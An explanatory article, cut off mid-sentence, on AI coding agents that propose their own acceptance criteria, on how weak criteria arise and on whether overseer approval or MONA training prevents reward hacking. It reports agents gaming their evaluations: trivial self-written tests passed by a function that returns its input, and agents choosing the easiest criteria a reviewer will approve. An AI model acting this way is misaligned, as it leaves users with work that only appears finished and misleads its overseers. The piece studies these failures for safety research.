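# When AI agents propose their own acceptance criteria: weak proposals and how to review them

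## What it means for an agent to propose its own acceptance criteria

Acceptance criteria are the stated conditions that finished work must meet to be accepted. In software, they are usually short statements of what the program does with a given input. Customers, product managers and testers have traditionally written them, but several current tools have an AI agent write them. An AI agent is a language model that edits files, runs programs and works through many steps without a human at each one. The agent drafts the acceptance criteria for its own work, and an overseer, who may be a person or another model, approves the draft.

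### From request to score

A user makes a short request, and the agent proposes acceptance criteria. The overseer then approves, amends or rejects them. Drafting and review together make up the proposal stage. The agent then does the work, and a person, a test program or a model scores the result against the approved criteria.

Commercial tools already propose acceptance criteria. Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, turns the single sentence "Add a review system for products" into user stories, each with acceptance criteria. According to Kiro's *From chat to specs*, the user can edit the resulting files before the tool writes any code.

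Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a version with no human reviewer in March 2026. One model expanded a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification. A second, the generator, took the specification a piece at a time and proposed what it would build and how to verify success. A third, the evaluator, reviewed each proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed. Only then did the generator write code, which the evaluator afterwards tried out and graded. A one-sentence request for a retro game maker grew into sixteen features over ten rounds of work, and the contract for the third round alone held 27 criteria. (When a more capable model came out, the engineer dropped the rounds and kept a single evaluation at the end.)

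Developers let agents draft acceptance criteria mostly because their own requests give little detail. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 718 opening prompts that developers had typed to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer stated a problem and added little or nothing else. Only about 5% included the behaviour the developer wanted or the reason for wanting a feature, although including the desired behaviour in a bug report raised the rate of successful fixes by 8 percentage points. The agent is often well placed to fill in what is missing, since it has just read the code. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented but realistic example in which an agent finds two conflicting conventions in a codebase for splitting long results into pages. The agent sets out both options with their consequences, and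 the responsible engineer picks one in a single line.

The agent does not know everything the user wants, though. If a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the right output might be 1, 2, 3, 4 or it might be 1, 3, 4. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses this example to argue that only the user can say whether a specification is right. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such missing information matters, using 100 tasks built from paid jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered software that passed every acceptance test on 6% of the tasks when it had no contact with the client, 49% after it questioned a simulated client, and 75% when it had the complete requirements. An agent that drafts criteria from the request alone is likely to leave out many of the requirements behind that difference, because nobody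 told it about them.

### Correct lists and complete lists

We can define a good list of criteria precisely using two sets. Let $I$ be the set of good solutions, meaning finished work that the user would be content with after inspecting it as closely as they liked. Let $C$ be the set of solutions that meet the criteria. The criteria are *correct* if every good solution meets them ($I \subseteq C$), and *complete* if every bad solution fails at least one of them ($C \subseteq I$). They are *weak* if they are not complete, meaning that some bad solution meets them all. A *vacuous* criterion is one that every solution meets, so removing it leaves $C$ unchanged.

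Finished work has to pass every line. If $C_i$ is the set that line $i$ accepts, then

$$C = C_1 \cap C_2 \cap \dots \cap C_n .$$

The list is therefore correct exactly when each line is correct. Completeness can't be checked line by line, because it depends on which solutions satisfy all the lines together. A reviewer who only asks of each line "would a good solution do this?" is checking the list's correctness but not its completeness.

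Researchers who write about specifications share these two notions but name them differently. Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it does not reject valid work and "complete" if it rejects wrong work. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) uses the two words the other way round. The same paper points out the main difficulty, which is that only the user knows the intended set, so no program can check whether $C$ equals $I$. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, avoid this problem by running an existing program and comparing the specification with its behaviour. This measures how well the specification fits the code, not how well it fits what the user wanted. It also cannot be done at the proposal stage, because there is no code to compare with.

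### A refund that moves no money

Díaz and colleagues use a fictitious payments service as their running example, and its refund operation suits the present problem well. Suppose a developer asks an agent for an endpoint (an address to which other programs send requests) that refunds a captured payment, one that the merchant has already collected. The agent proposes:

- **A.** A valid request returns status 200, the web's code for success, and a refund id.
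- **B.** After a full refund, the payment reads "refunded".
- **C.** A request without an amount returns status 400, the code for a malformed request.

The developer approves, and the agent writes this:

```
refund(payment, request):
    if request has no amount: return 400
    if request.amount == payment.amount:
        payment.status = "refunded"
    return 200, new_random_id()
```

For a valid refund request, the code returns 200 and an id it has made up. If the request is for the full amount, the code marks the payment "refunded", and if the amount is missing, it returns 400. The code meets all three criteria without ever contacting the bank or the card processor. The customer waits for money that nobody has sent, while the merchant's records show the payment as refunded.

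A, B and C are each correct and relevant, because a good refund endpoint does all three things. But they cover only what the endpoint reports about a refund, not the refund itself. For the same operation, Díaz and colleagues require that a refund of any amount up to the captured amount happens exactly once, however often the client retries with the same key. Their test sends one request twice and checks for a single ledger entry. The code above fails this test because it writes no ledger entry.

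Experts can miss a weak specification. Lahiri reports one for finding the common elements of two lists. The specification required that every element of the result appear in both inputs and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", although the empty list satisfies it for any pair of inputs.

### Forms of weakness

Trivial conditions are the crudest form. The clearest measurements come from formal verification, where a program called a verifier tries to prove that code satisfies a written specification. The part of the specification about the result is the *postcondition*, and any code will satisfy a postcondition that just reads "true". *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) collected 14,936 specifications that a verifier had accepted, nearly all written by language models, and found that 22.7% had no postcondition at all. The share was about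 a third for the two approaches that sent a model back for up to ten rounds of repair, and 2.6% for a set of prompts that allowed three. These approaches also differed in other ways, so the repeated demand to get past the verifier is only one possible explanation. Criterion A in the refund list is almost vacuous, because nearly any handler that runs without crashing will meet it.

An omission is harder to see because there is no line to object to. The refund list doesn't require that the money be transferred, or rule out paying the customer twice. Díaz and colleagues describe a candidate implementation that checks for an existing refund and creates one if there is none. If two identical requests arrive together, both can check before either has created a refund, and the customer gets paid twice. That code still meets A, B and C. Díaz and colleagues remark that, judged against a vague ticket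 such as "add refunds", it looks as plausible as the designs without the flaw.

A strongly worded criterion can still have an easy test. If the test for "exactly once" sends the second request after the first has finished, the look-then-create code passes because it finds the existing refund. Only simultaneous requests expose the fault. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) recommends that an acceptance set cover approved, deficient, incomplete, conflicting and out-of-scope inputs. Criterion C covers one incomplete input, a missing amount, which is about the easiest kind of bad request to handle. Testing a negative amount, an amount larger than the payment and an already refunded payment would reveal more.

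When a criterion is vague, whoever does the scoring decides the boundary of $C$. Guidance on rubrics, the lists of criteria a model uses to grade another model's answers, repeatedly warns against vague wording. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) lists "the response must be accurate" as an example to avoid, and *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns that ambiguous criteria make the judge a source of noise. In Anthropic's early runs, the errors tended toward approval. The evaluator found real faults, then concluded that they did not matter and approved the work. An evaluator like that would approve almost any work under a criterion such as "the endpoint handles errors properly".

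The last form lies in the conditions under which a criterion applies. A *precondition* restricts a promise to certain inputs, and any behaviour passes on the rest. Misu and colleagues show a model-written specification for a function that swaps the case of letters and returns other characters unchanged. The precondition excluded "+" and "~", which the function handles correctly. For lowercase input, the postcondition required only that the result be some capital letter, so turning "a" into "Q" would have passed. In the refund list, if "valid" means a first request for the full amount, criterion A doesn't cover partial refunds or retries. Criterion B is also conditional. Read literally, it applies only after a full refund, so code that never refunds anything cannot violate it.

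### Reward, reinforcement learning and reward hacking

A *reward* is a number that a scoring procedure assigns to a model's output during training. In the simplest version of the sequence above, work that meets all the approved criteria gets 1 and other work gets 0. Trainers can also have a judge score each criterion separately and add up the results by weight. Either way, the reward depends on $C$, while the designer cares about $I$. Work in $C$ but outside $I$ is therefore rewarded even though the designer doesn't want it, as when the bogus refund gets the same 1 as a real one.

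*Reinforcement learning* adjusts a model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Huang and colleagues use a common variant in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. The training program gives each attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, an advantage relative to its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} .$$

Training then makes attempts with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. Suppose there are four attempts, each consisting of a proposal and the work that follows, and the overseer approves all four proposals. Two attempts propose an easy list and pass it, so each gets a reward of 1. The other two propose a demanding list and fail it, so each gets 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives the easy pair an advantage of +1 and the demanding pair −1. If the update covers the whole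 attempt, it makes easy lists more likely, along with whatever work came after them. This can happen without anyone intending it, including the model. Updates ordinarily stop when training ends, so a deployed agent gets no reward for proposing an easy list, but it may still propose one because training made easy lists more likely.

*Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of giving it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the wider pattern, in which behaviour satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead. In another, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along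 the course, and learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. In both cases, a person wrote the specification and the agent exploited a flaw in it. Krakovna and colleagues note that designers commonly assume the agent's actions cannot affect the specification. This assumption can fail outside a sandbox. For example, a traffic system could nudge its users towards destinations that are easier to reach. An agent asked to draft its own acceptance criteria affects the specification directly.

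### Does approval stop the gaming or relocate it?

The overseer's approval is supposed to be the safeguard. The result in the four-attempt example depended on the overseer approving the easy lists as readily as the demanding ones. People who have thought about the problem disagree about how much to rely on overseers to avoid this.

One view is that having an overseer approve the agent's criteria before work begins largely works, because the agreed list shows how the agent has understood the request and prevents it from redefining success later. An agent that writes tests before code is one example. Another view is that approval shifts the gaming to the proposal, because the agent benefits from criteria that are both easy to meet and likely to be approved. Some would therefore change the incentives, either by having someone other than the working agent draft the criteria or by rewarding the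 drafter for something other than passing. Others would test the criteria by running deliberately wrong solutions against them and counting how many are rejected.

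## The case for approving criteria before work begins

### A short list and an early decision

The simplest argument for approving criteria first is that they are short. The refund list has three lines, and a developer can read it in under a minute. The finished endpoint would have input checks, a database change, calls to a card processor and tests for all of these, and a serious fault could be in a single branch. Someone who would miss that fault in the code may still notice that the refund criteria don't include sending any money.

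Finished software can also look right when it isn't. In the work Anthropic described in March 2026, the engineer gave the request for a retro game maker to both a single agent and the three-model system. The single agent's program looked much as the engineer had expected. The engineer had to try playing a game to find that the characters on the screen didn't respond to input. The connection between the characters' definitions and the running game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where.

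An agreed list also settles what counts as done before there is any result to defend. Judgements made afterwards are less steady. The same engineer found that agents asked to grade their own work praised it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, found that rechecking can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. They had a model match nine invoices against a company's recorded expenses and look for a $40 discrepancy. In five trials where the model had found it, they asked the model to verify its own reconciliation, and in three of them it switched to a wrong answer. Writing a criterion down beforehand leaves the judge less to reinterpret, though it doesn't make the judge reliable.

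Mistakes are also easier to fix before work begins. Adding "the card processor confirms the transfer" to the refund list takes one line, whereas discovering the omission after release means paying back customers and repairing the merchant's records. *SPOQ* (Carbowitz and Kumar, 2026) describes a method for dividing a software project among several agents, with a scored review of the plan before work starts. It reports that plans scoring below 90 out of 100 on any measure needed rework in over half of cases, compared with less than 10% for plans that averaged above 95. These figures come from using the method, not from an experiment, and the low-scoring plans may have belonged to harder projects.

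The proposal also shows the user how the agent has understood the request. If the agent has misread Lahiri's ambiguous request to remove duplicates, the user can correct it before it writes any code. Written criteria seem to help even when nobody is gaming the evaluation. In an earlier experiment with web page design, Anthropic's engineer put four grading criteria into the generator's instructions. Even before the evaluator gave any feedback, the generator's first attempts were noticeably better than those of a model without the criteria.

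None of this removes the agent's incentive to propose an easy list of criteria. A defender of approval can reply that a competent reviewer will reject an easy list, or that developers can design training so that the agent gains nothing by proposing one. Several working systems rely on the reviewer. The evidence about training comes mainly from an experiment at Google DeepMind.

### Anthropic's sprint contracts

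Anthropic's engineer calls the agreed criteria a *sprint contract*, a sprint being one round of building devoted to one feature. The contract is needed because the specification is deliberately vague. The engineer told the planner to keep to the product and its broad technical design, fearing that a mistaken detail would carry through into all later work. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator therefore had to define testable behaviour for a feature such as a level editor.

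The evaluator then tested the running application against the contract, using a tool that clicks and types in a browser as a user would. It also checked the program's interfaces and database. It graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality as well, each with a minimum score. A sprint that fell below any minimum went back to the generator with a description of the faults. The 27 criteria for the third sprint covered only the level editor. The engineer reports that criteria this detailed let the generator act on the evaluator's findings without further investigation.

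The three-model system and the single agent both used Claude Opus 4.5, but the three-model system cost more than twenty times as much. The engineer could play the game it produced. The physics were rough and one generated level contained a wall too high to jump, but the central feature worked. It is hard to credit the contract with this because, besides the contract, the single agent lacked the planner, the separate testing and the repeated repairs, any of which might explain the working game. The comparison also rests on one prompt, and the person who built the system judged the results.

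A separate evaluator did not by itself make the review demanding. Besides excusing faults it had found, the evaluator tested superficially in early runs and rarely tried edge cases, so it missed subtler bugs. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs for judgements to disagree with and rewrote its instructions to correct them. Even then, the evaluator missed bugs in deeply nested features that it had not tested thoroughly. The engineer observed this in reviews of finished work, but the same evaluator reviewed the proposals, and there is little reason to expect that it was stricter with those.

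The engineer dropped the contracts along with the sprints because Claude Opus 4.6 could keep a long build coherent without sprints, not because the criteria were poor. The evaluator still had a written standard in the planner's specification. In a trial with a music production program, which took about four hours and cost $124, it reported that clips on the timeline couldn't be moved and that the instruments had no control panels. It could call these failures because the specification explicitly required both features. The engineer kept the planner because the generator, given only the raw prompt, began building without writing a specification and produced an application with fewer features.

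### Two systems that approve the plan

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues at Isotopes AI have a system that analyses financial data. A planner writes the acceptance criteria into its plan, and the system does not proceed until the user has approved both. Other models then write and run the code, but they can't mark it as finished. Separate models called *critics* compare the output with the criteria and can veto it. After a veto, the system tries again under the same plan. If the vetoes persist, the user has to replan.

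In the invoice task, a critic rejected the data extracted from a set of healthcare invoices because a criterion required invoice numbers and they were missing. The system needed four attempts to get them. Without that criterion, the table would have had all the right columns, but the invoice number column would have been empty, and the rest of the analysis would have run without an error.

Across 522 sessions with users, the first attempt passed in 130. In another 351, the critics objected and a later attempt succeeded. Users rejected the result in the remaining 41, or 7.9%. These figures measure the critics, not the user's approval of the plan. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues attribute the failures to ambiguous requests, matters of taste and unusual cases in the data. If the system enforced its approval gate as described, users had approved the plans in those 41 sessions too, so where the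 request was ambiguous, approving a plan had not revealed the ambiguity.

They also ran the invoice task repeatedly to compare the whole system with a single agent. The system found the right discrepancy in 18 of 20 trials and the single agent in 6 of 10. As in Anthropic's comparison, the two setups differ in much more than their criteria.

Carbowitz and Kumar come closer to measuring the effect of reviewing a plan. Their reviewer scores each plan from 0 to 100 on ten questions. One is whether the success criteria are SMART (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound), and another is whether the tasks cover all the success criteria. A plan passes if it averages at least 95 with no score below 90, and a single poorly specified task is enough to fail it. Neither question is about whether the criteria cover what the user wants. The refund list would score well on both, since "a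 valid request returns status 200" is specific, measurable and easy to assign a task to.

To test the method, Carbowitz and Kumar had agents build four applications under three sets of conditions. The results are averages over the four.

| | No checks during the work | Check on the code only | Checks on plan and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects per task | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Tests passed | 91.25% | 95.00% | 99.75% |
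| Rounds of rework | 3.75 | 1.75 | 1.00 |

The condition in the right-hand column added a plan review, but it also changed how the agents divided the work and which tasks they ran in parallel, so the column doesn't show the effect of plan review alone. The pass rates may also be unreliable. When Carbowitz and Kumar repeated the experiment with an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they recorded a pass rate of zero for the two conditions without a plan review, because the agents had written no tests. The pass rate therefore seems to count tests that the agents wrote for themselves, and easy tests would raise it.

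Another experiment on the same four tasks added a person who reviewed and revised the plan. Defects fell from 0.47 per task to 0.03, while rework rose from 1 round to 2.5. This appears to be strong support for human review before work begins. But the version without the person left more defects than the version with no checks had left in the earlier experiment (0.47 against 0.34). If results on the same tasks vary that much between experiments, the drop from 0.34 to 0.20 in the table could be partly due to chance.

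The clearest result comes from plans that nobody built. When Qwen wrote the plans, human review raised the share of requirements covered by at least one task from 88.75% to 95%. The reviewer added missing items, such as checks on who owns a record. However, these planning exercises came with written requirements, and a user who has typed a single sentence has no such document to compare a proposal with.

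### Rewarding the proposal for approval alone

All three systems apply approval after the agent has been trained. Any tendency to propose easy lists is already in place by then, so catching those lists depends on the reviewer. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) changes the training instead. Its method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", aims to remove the agent's incentive to set up easy rewards for itself, even if the overseer can't recognise when it does so.

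Approving criteria before work begins is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps. For example, an agent can score well by writing weak tests and then weak code that passes them. Weak tests gain it nothing extra if it then writes long, careful code, and weak code fails if the tests are good.

Suppose an agent acts in steps numbered up to $T$. At step $i$ it is in some state, and its policy determines what it does there. The action earns a reward $r_i$. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that maximises the current reward plus everything expected later:

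$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over possible outcomes, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With one step for proposing criteria and one for doing the work, the proposal's training signal is $r_1 + \gamma r_2$, where $r_1$ is the reward for the proposal and $r_2$ is the reward for the work, scored against the proposed criteria. Training therefore rewards anything in the proposal that makes $r_2$ easier to earn.

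*Myopic* training keeps only the first term:

$$r_i.$$

Farquhar and colleagues split each recorded attempt into its steps and train on each step as if it were a complete attempt, so the proposal gets credit only for $r_1$ and the work only for $r_2$.

An agent trained in this way has no reason to prepare for later steps, which would be a problem if good work depends on preparation. The overseer therefore supplies the foresight. An *approval reward* $r^A$ expresses the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Adding it to the immediate reward $r^I$ gives the full MONA objective:

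$$r^I_i + r^A_i.$$

The overseer may take a long time over the estimate, consult other people or commission research, but must not use the actual outcome of the agent's action. That would make the estimate depend on later rewards again. In a separate experiment with loan decisions, reward hacking returned when approval was based on simulated outcomes.

In the previous section's four attempts, ordinary training favoured the two easy lists because they led to passing work. MONA would compare the four proposals on approval alone, without crediting them for what happened afterwards. The overseer approved all four, so none stands above the average and the easy lists gain nothing, even though the overseer is no better at spotting an easy list than before.

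Farquhar and colleagues express this as a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive on something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. They find these incentives by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it influences. A control incentive exists wherever a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through the thing in question, to a reward that counts in the training objective. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all those states and rewards. Under MONA, later rewards don't count, so the agent has control incentives only on the state that its action immediately affects, the immediate reward and the approval reward. Training therefore gives an agent that proposes criteria no incentive to make its later work easy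 to pass, although the agent still gains by pleasing the approver.

Short-sighted training can still produce far-sighted behaviour if the approval is good enough. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy when the approval reward equals the value that an optimal policy would go on to achieve. When the reward equals the value that some expert would go on to achieve, the trained agent does at least as well as that expert on average. No real overseer can estimate these values exactly, but the results show that MONA's performance depends on how well the overseer judges the future.

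### An agent that writes its own tests

One experiment in *MONA* closely resembles an agent proposing its own acceptance criteria. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, received a programming problem in plain language, such as deciding whether a triangle has two equal sides. It first had to write ten test cases, each with an input and the expected output. It then saw the problem again with its tests and wrote a function to solve it. The tests served as acceptance criteria for the function.

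A fixed copy of the same model served as the overseer. It gave a test 1 point if the input was valid and the expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise, then averaged the points. It did not rate how much of the problem the tests covered, so ten copies of one correct test could get full marks. In the terms of the previous section, the overseer checked whether each criterion was correct but not whether the list was complete.

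The function's reward was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code. Farquhar and colleagues gave the reward for the tests one tenth of the weight of the reward for the code. An invented example with these weights shows why ordinary training favours trivial tests. Suppose a genuine solution has 200 characters and passes nine of ten varied tests, while a function that just returns its input has about 35 characters and passes ten copies of a trivial one. Leaving aside small terms for formatting, and with $\gamma = 1$, the rewards are:

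| | Varied tests, genuine solution | Trivial tests, input returned |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Code | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 1.00 − 0.07 = 0.93 |
| Total | 0.60 | 1.03 |

Ordinary training scores the test-writing step by the total and so favours the trivial tests, while MONA scores it by the top row, where the two options are equal. Much of the difference in the total comes from the length penalty, which typically took between 0.2 and 1.0 off an answer's score, as much as failing two to ten of the ten tests. An experiment with a milder penalty might have produced less gaming.

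The researchers had to handicap the model to leave room for improvement, since Google had already trained it heavily on problems of this kind. Their prompt told it it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. They acknowledge that this probably affected how the model explored and learned. They report that without the handicap, ordinary training still led to reward hacking and MONA still didn't, but the MONA agent learned nothing new.

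The problems came from a cleaned and extended version of a public collection, with 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. Each had ten to twenty held-back tests, which the agent had not written, for checking the finished function. The researchers trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, ten times each from different random starting points. The two methods used the same feedback and differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted towards the tests.

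Both agents became better programmers over the first 300 to 400 training steps, but their tests were already diverging. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of every word in a text, the ordinary agent tested only single words and the empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space. Both agents got some expected outputs wrong.

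After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was plainly gaming its tests. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order:

```
input:     [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]
expected:  [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]

def test_function(A):
    return A
```

The function passes all of these tests without sorting anything. Later in training, the agent under ordinary training settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. The MONA agent solved the sorting problem with Python's built-in sorting function and kept improving. Ordinary training produced higher reward than MONA but worse results on the held-back checks. Both agents had tried the easy-test strategy, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

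This is the best evidence that approval can work. The overseer was a small model that ignored coverage, and the MONA agent still didn't learn to exploit this. But nothing in its reward encouraged broad coverage either. The most likely explanation is that MONA left the model's existing test-writing habits largely unchanged, while ordinary training eroded them. An agent that started with narrow tests would have had little reason to broaden them, and might even have had a slight reason not to, since the expected output is easier to get right for a simple input than for a difficult one.

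The problems were also unusually clear. The researchers generated twenty solutions to each and kept only the problems whose solutions mostly behaved alike. The agent therefore had a full statement of what the function should do, which developers seldom provide. If an agent omits a requirement because nobody told it about one, removing the incentive to cheat won't fix the omission.

### How far the method reaches

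The experiment used two steps and a model from 2024. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) took up another of the original experiments, in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. The designers want one box in the hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees one go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can score twice. Using results the original team had released, Heath confirmed that ordinary training led to this trick in 91.5% of cases. With MONA and a perfect approver, the agent never used the trick and did as intended in 99.9% of cases.

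Heath then replaced the perfect approver with one that learned from examples. This approver estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour and how likely it was to belong to the trick, and used the difference as the approval reward. In the best run, the agent never used the trick but did what the designers wanted in only 11.9% of cases. Heath attributes this to too little training, which is plausible because this run had 1,536 training steps and the original experiments had about a million. Still, a real reviewer of acceptance criteria is much more like the learned approver than the perfect one, and the run shows that an agent can avoid reward hacking by accomplishing very little.

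Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not address reward hacking within a single step. In the test-writing experiment, the agent could look up the expected outputs in its own tests and write a function that returns them one by one, even if the tests were excellent. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are usually easier to detect, and advise designers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately. The proposal stage fits that advice because it makes the criteria a separate step that is small enough to read, while the work that follows may be far too large to evaluate as a single step.

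MONA also doesn't guarantee good behaviour over several steps. An agent may take an action that happens to make later reward easier to get, because the action also looks good to the overseer at the time. The agent may also have acquired aims elsewhere in its training that lead it to make its later work easy. MONA only ensures that this part of the training doesn't reward it for doing so.

MONA also limits performance, because the agent doesn't learn good long-term strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The MONA paper gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which top players thought was a blunder until the game was over. An overseer would be unlikely to have approved the move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have had trouble learning it. Similarly, an overseer who approves only familiar criteria may reject an unusual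 list that suits the task better.

For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought those systems were weak enough, and the stakes low enough, that developers could monitor for reward hacking and correct it when they found it. They made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them. They also expected the need for MONA to grow as agents took on work with vague success criteria, where an agent's actions can affect its own ratings. An agent that drafts its own acceptance criteria can already affect its ratings this way.

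## The case that approval moves the gaming to the proposal

Even when a reviewer rejects bad lists, the agent still chooses which of the lists the reviewer would approve to propose. A hurried developer might approve the three refund criteria, but would probably also approve a version that requires the card processor to confirm the transfer, or one that requires a single refund when two identical requests arrive together. If the agent is rewarded for passing, it has most reason to propose the original three, because a refund that moves no money would pass them.

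The same reasoning applies to any task. Adding a criterion can only shrink the set $C$ of solutions that pass, so it never makes a given piece of work more likely to pass. Let $S$ be the set of lists that the reviewer would sign, and let $p(L)$ be the probability that the agent's work meets list $L$. Training that rewards passing pushes the agent towards

$$L^* = \arg\max_{L \in S} p(L),$$

which is the easiest list in $S$. The reviewer determines what is in $S$, but the agent picks from it. It then has little need to cheat in the work itself, since the standard is already easy to meet. It doesn't have to lie in the proposal either, since every line of the refund list is correct.

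### The agenda-setter model

Economists who study voting analysed a similar situation in the 1970s. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget that residents can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending reverts to a fallback that the law sets in advance. The official, whom they call the agenda setter, wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want. Each voter has an ideal level of spending and likes other levels less the further they are from it on either side. If $E$ is the proposed spending and $E_0$ the fallback, the setter's problem is

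$$\max E \quad \text{such that at least half the voters like } E \text{ at least as well as } E_0 .$$

Suppose there is one voter, whose ideal spending level is $10 million and who dislikes overspending exactly as much as underspending. If the fallback is $6 million, the voter will accept anything up to $14 million, so the setter proposes $14 million. If the fallback is zero, the setter can get $20 million. In both cases, the voter ends up no better off than if they had rejected the proposal. If the fallback is $10 million, the setter can't get an increase.

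Romer and Rosenthal prove that the pattern holds with many voters. As long as the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it either raises the approved spending or leaves it unchanged. In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one, and if it is bad enough they approve a bridge that all of them think too expensive. The voters would do better if someone else could propose a cheaper bridge, because they could then reject the department's proposal and wait. Romer and Rosenthal had not yet tested the theory when they published it. They suggested testing it on school budgets in Oregon, where a district's fallback depended on its tax base in 1916.

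The same reasoning applies to an agent proposing criteria, except that it pushes for easier criteria where the official pushes for more spending. The overseer's fallback is whatever they would have without the agent's list, which might mean writing their own or letting the work go ahead with none. Someone who only had time to type a one-sentence request has a poor fallback and may knowingly approve a mediocre list. An engineer who has kept a thorough set of refund criteria from an earlier project has a good fallback, so the agent has to offer something about as good.

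Overwork makes the fallback worse. In the 1970s, Congress was considering "zero-base" reviews, which would periodically require government programmes to justify their budgets from zero. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could strengthen the agencies it was meant to restrain. A committee swamped with reviews might become lax about any programme it was unwilling to lose, and the agency could then ask for more. A reviewer with forty proposals to approve, each holding up work that somebody is waiting for, is in a similar position.

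The model assumes that voters know exactly what they are voting on, so it describes only the loss that remains when the reviewer fully understands the list. A real reviewer may also approve a weak list because they haven't noticed what is missing. The model also assumes that the proposer knows what the voters will accept. A trained agent doesn't know this at first, but training on thousands of approvals and rejections can shape its proposals as though it did.

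### When the overseer may amend the list

The official's advantage depends on voters being able to say only yes or no. If the single voter above could amend the proposal, they would change $14 million to $10 million and approve that, whatever the fallback was. Most overseers of coding agents can amend a proposal by editing the file or asking for another criterion. If a developer adds "the card processor confirms the transfer" to the refund list, a fake refund no longer meets the criteria.

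But the voter knows their ideal, while an overseer often doesn't have a complete list of requirements in mind. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and the overseer has a one-half probability of noticing and adding each one the agent leaves out. If the agent proposes nine, the final list will have 9.5 on average. If it proposes six, the final list will have eight on average. The overseer restores half of the missing requirements on average in both cases, but the agent still gets an easier list by leaving more out. That would change if large gaps made the overseer suspicious enough to search harder, or to discard the draft and start again.

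Controlling the agenda can matter outside spending votes too. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reported that, in some circumstances, someone who controls only a committee's agenda can apparently control its decision, although the limits of this influence were still unknown.

### How strict does a reviewer have to be?

A constructed example shows how much depends on the reviewer. An agent can propose easy, medium or full criteria. Its work would pass them with probability 0.95, 0.75 and 0.50 respectively. Three reviewers differ in how often they approve each list:

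| Probability of approval | Easy | Medium | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless reviewer | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Middling reviewer | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Strict reviewer | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.98 |

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 if the reviewer approves its list and the work then passes, and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is the probability of approval multiplied by the probability of passing:

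| Expected reward | Easy | Medium | Full | Best proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless reviewer | 0.903 | 0.728 | 0.490 | Easy |
| Middling reviewer | 0.570 | 0.675 | 0.490 | Medium |
| Strict reviewer | 0.095 | 0.300 | 0.490 | Full |

All three reviewers prefer the full list, but only the strict one gets it. The middling reviewer rejects 40% of easy lists, which would look like conscientious reviewing, but still gets medium criteria. The full list is the agent's best choice only if the reviewer approves fewer than 52% of easy lists (0.49 ÷ 0.95) and fewer than 65% of medium lists (0.49 ÷ 0.75). The harder the task is for the agent, the stricter the reviewer has to be. If the agent passed full criteria only 20% of the time, the reviewer would have to approve fewer than 21% of easy lists.

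Even the strict reviewer has a problem if the agent can try again after a rejection at no cost. It can then propose the easy list, fall back on the medium one, and offer the full one last. Its expected reward is

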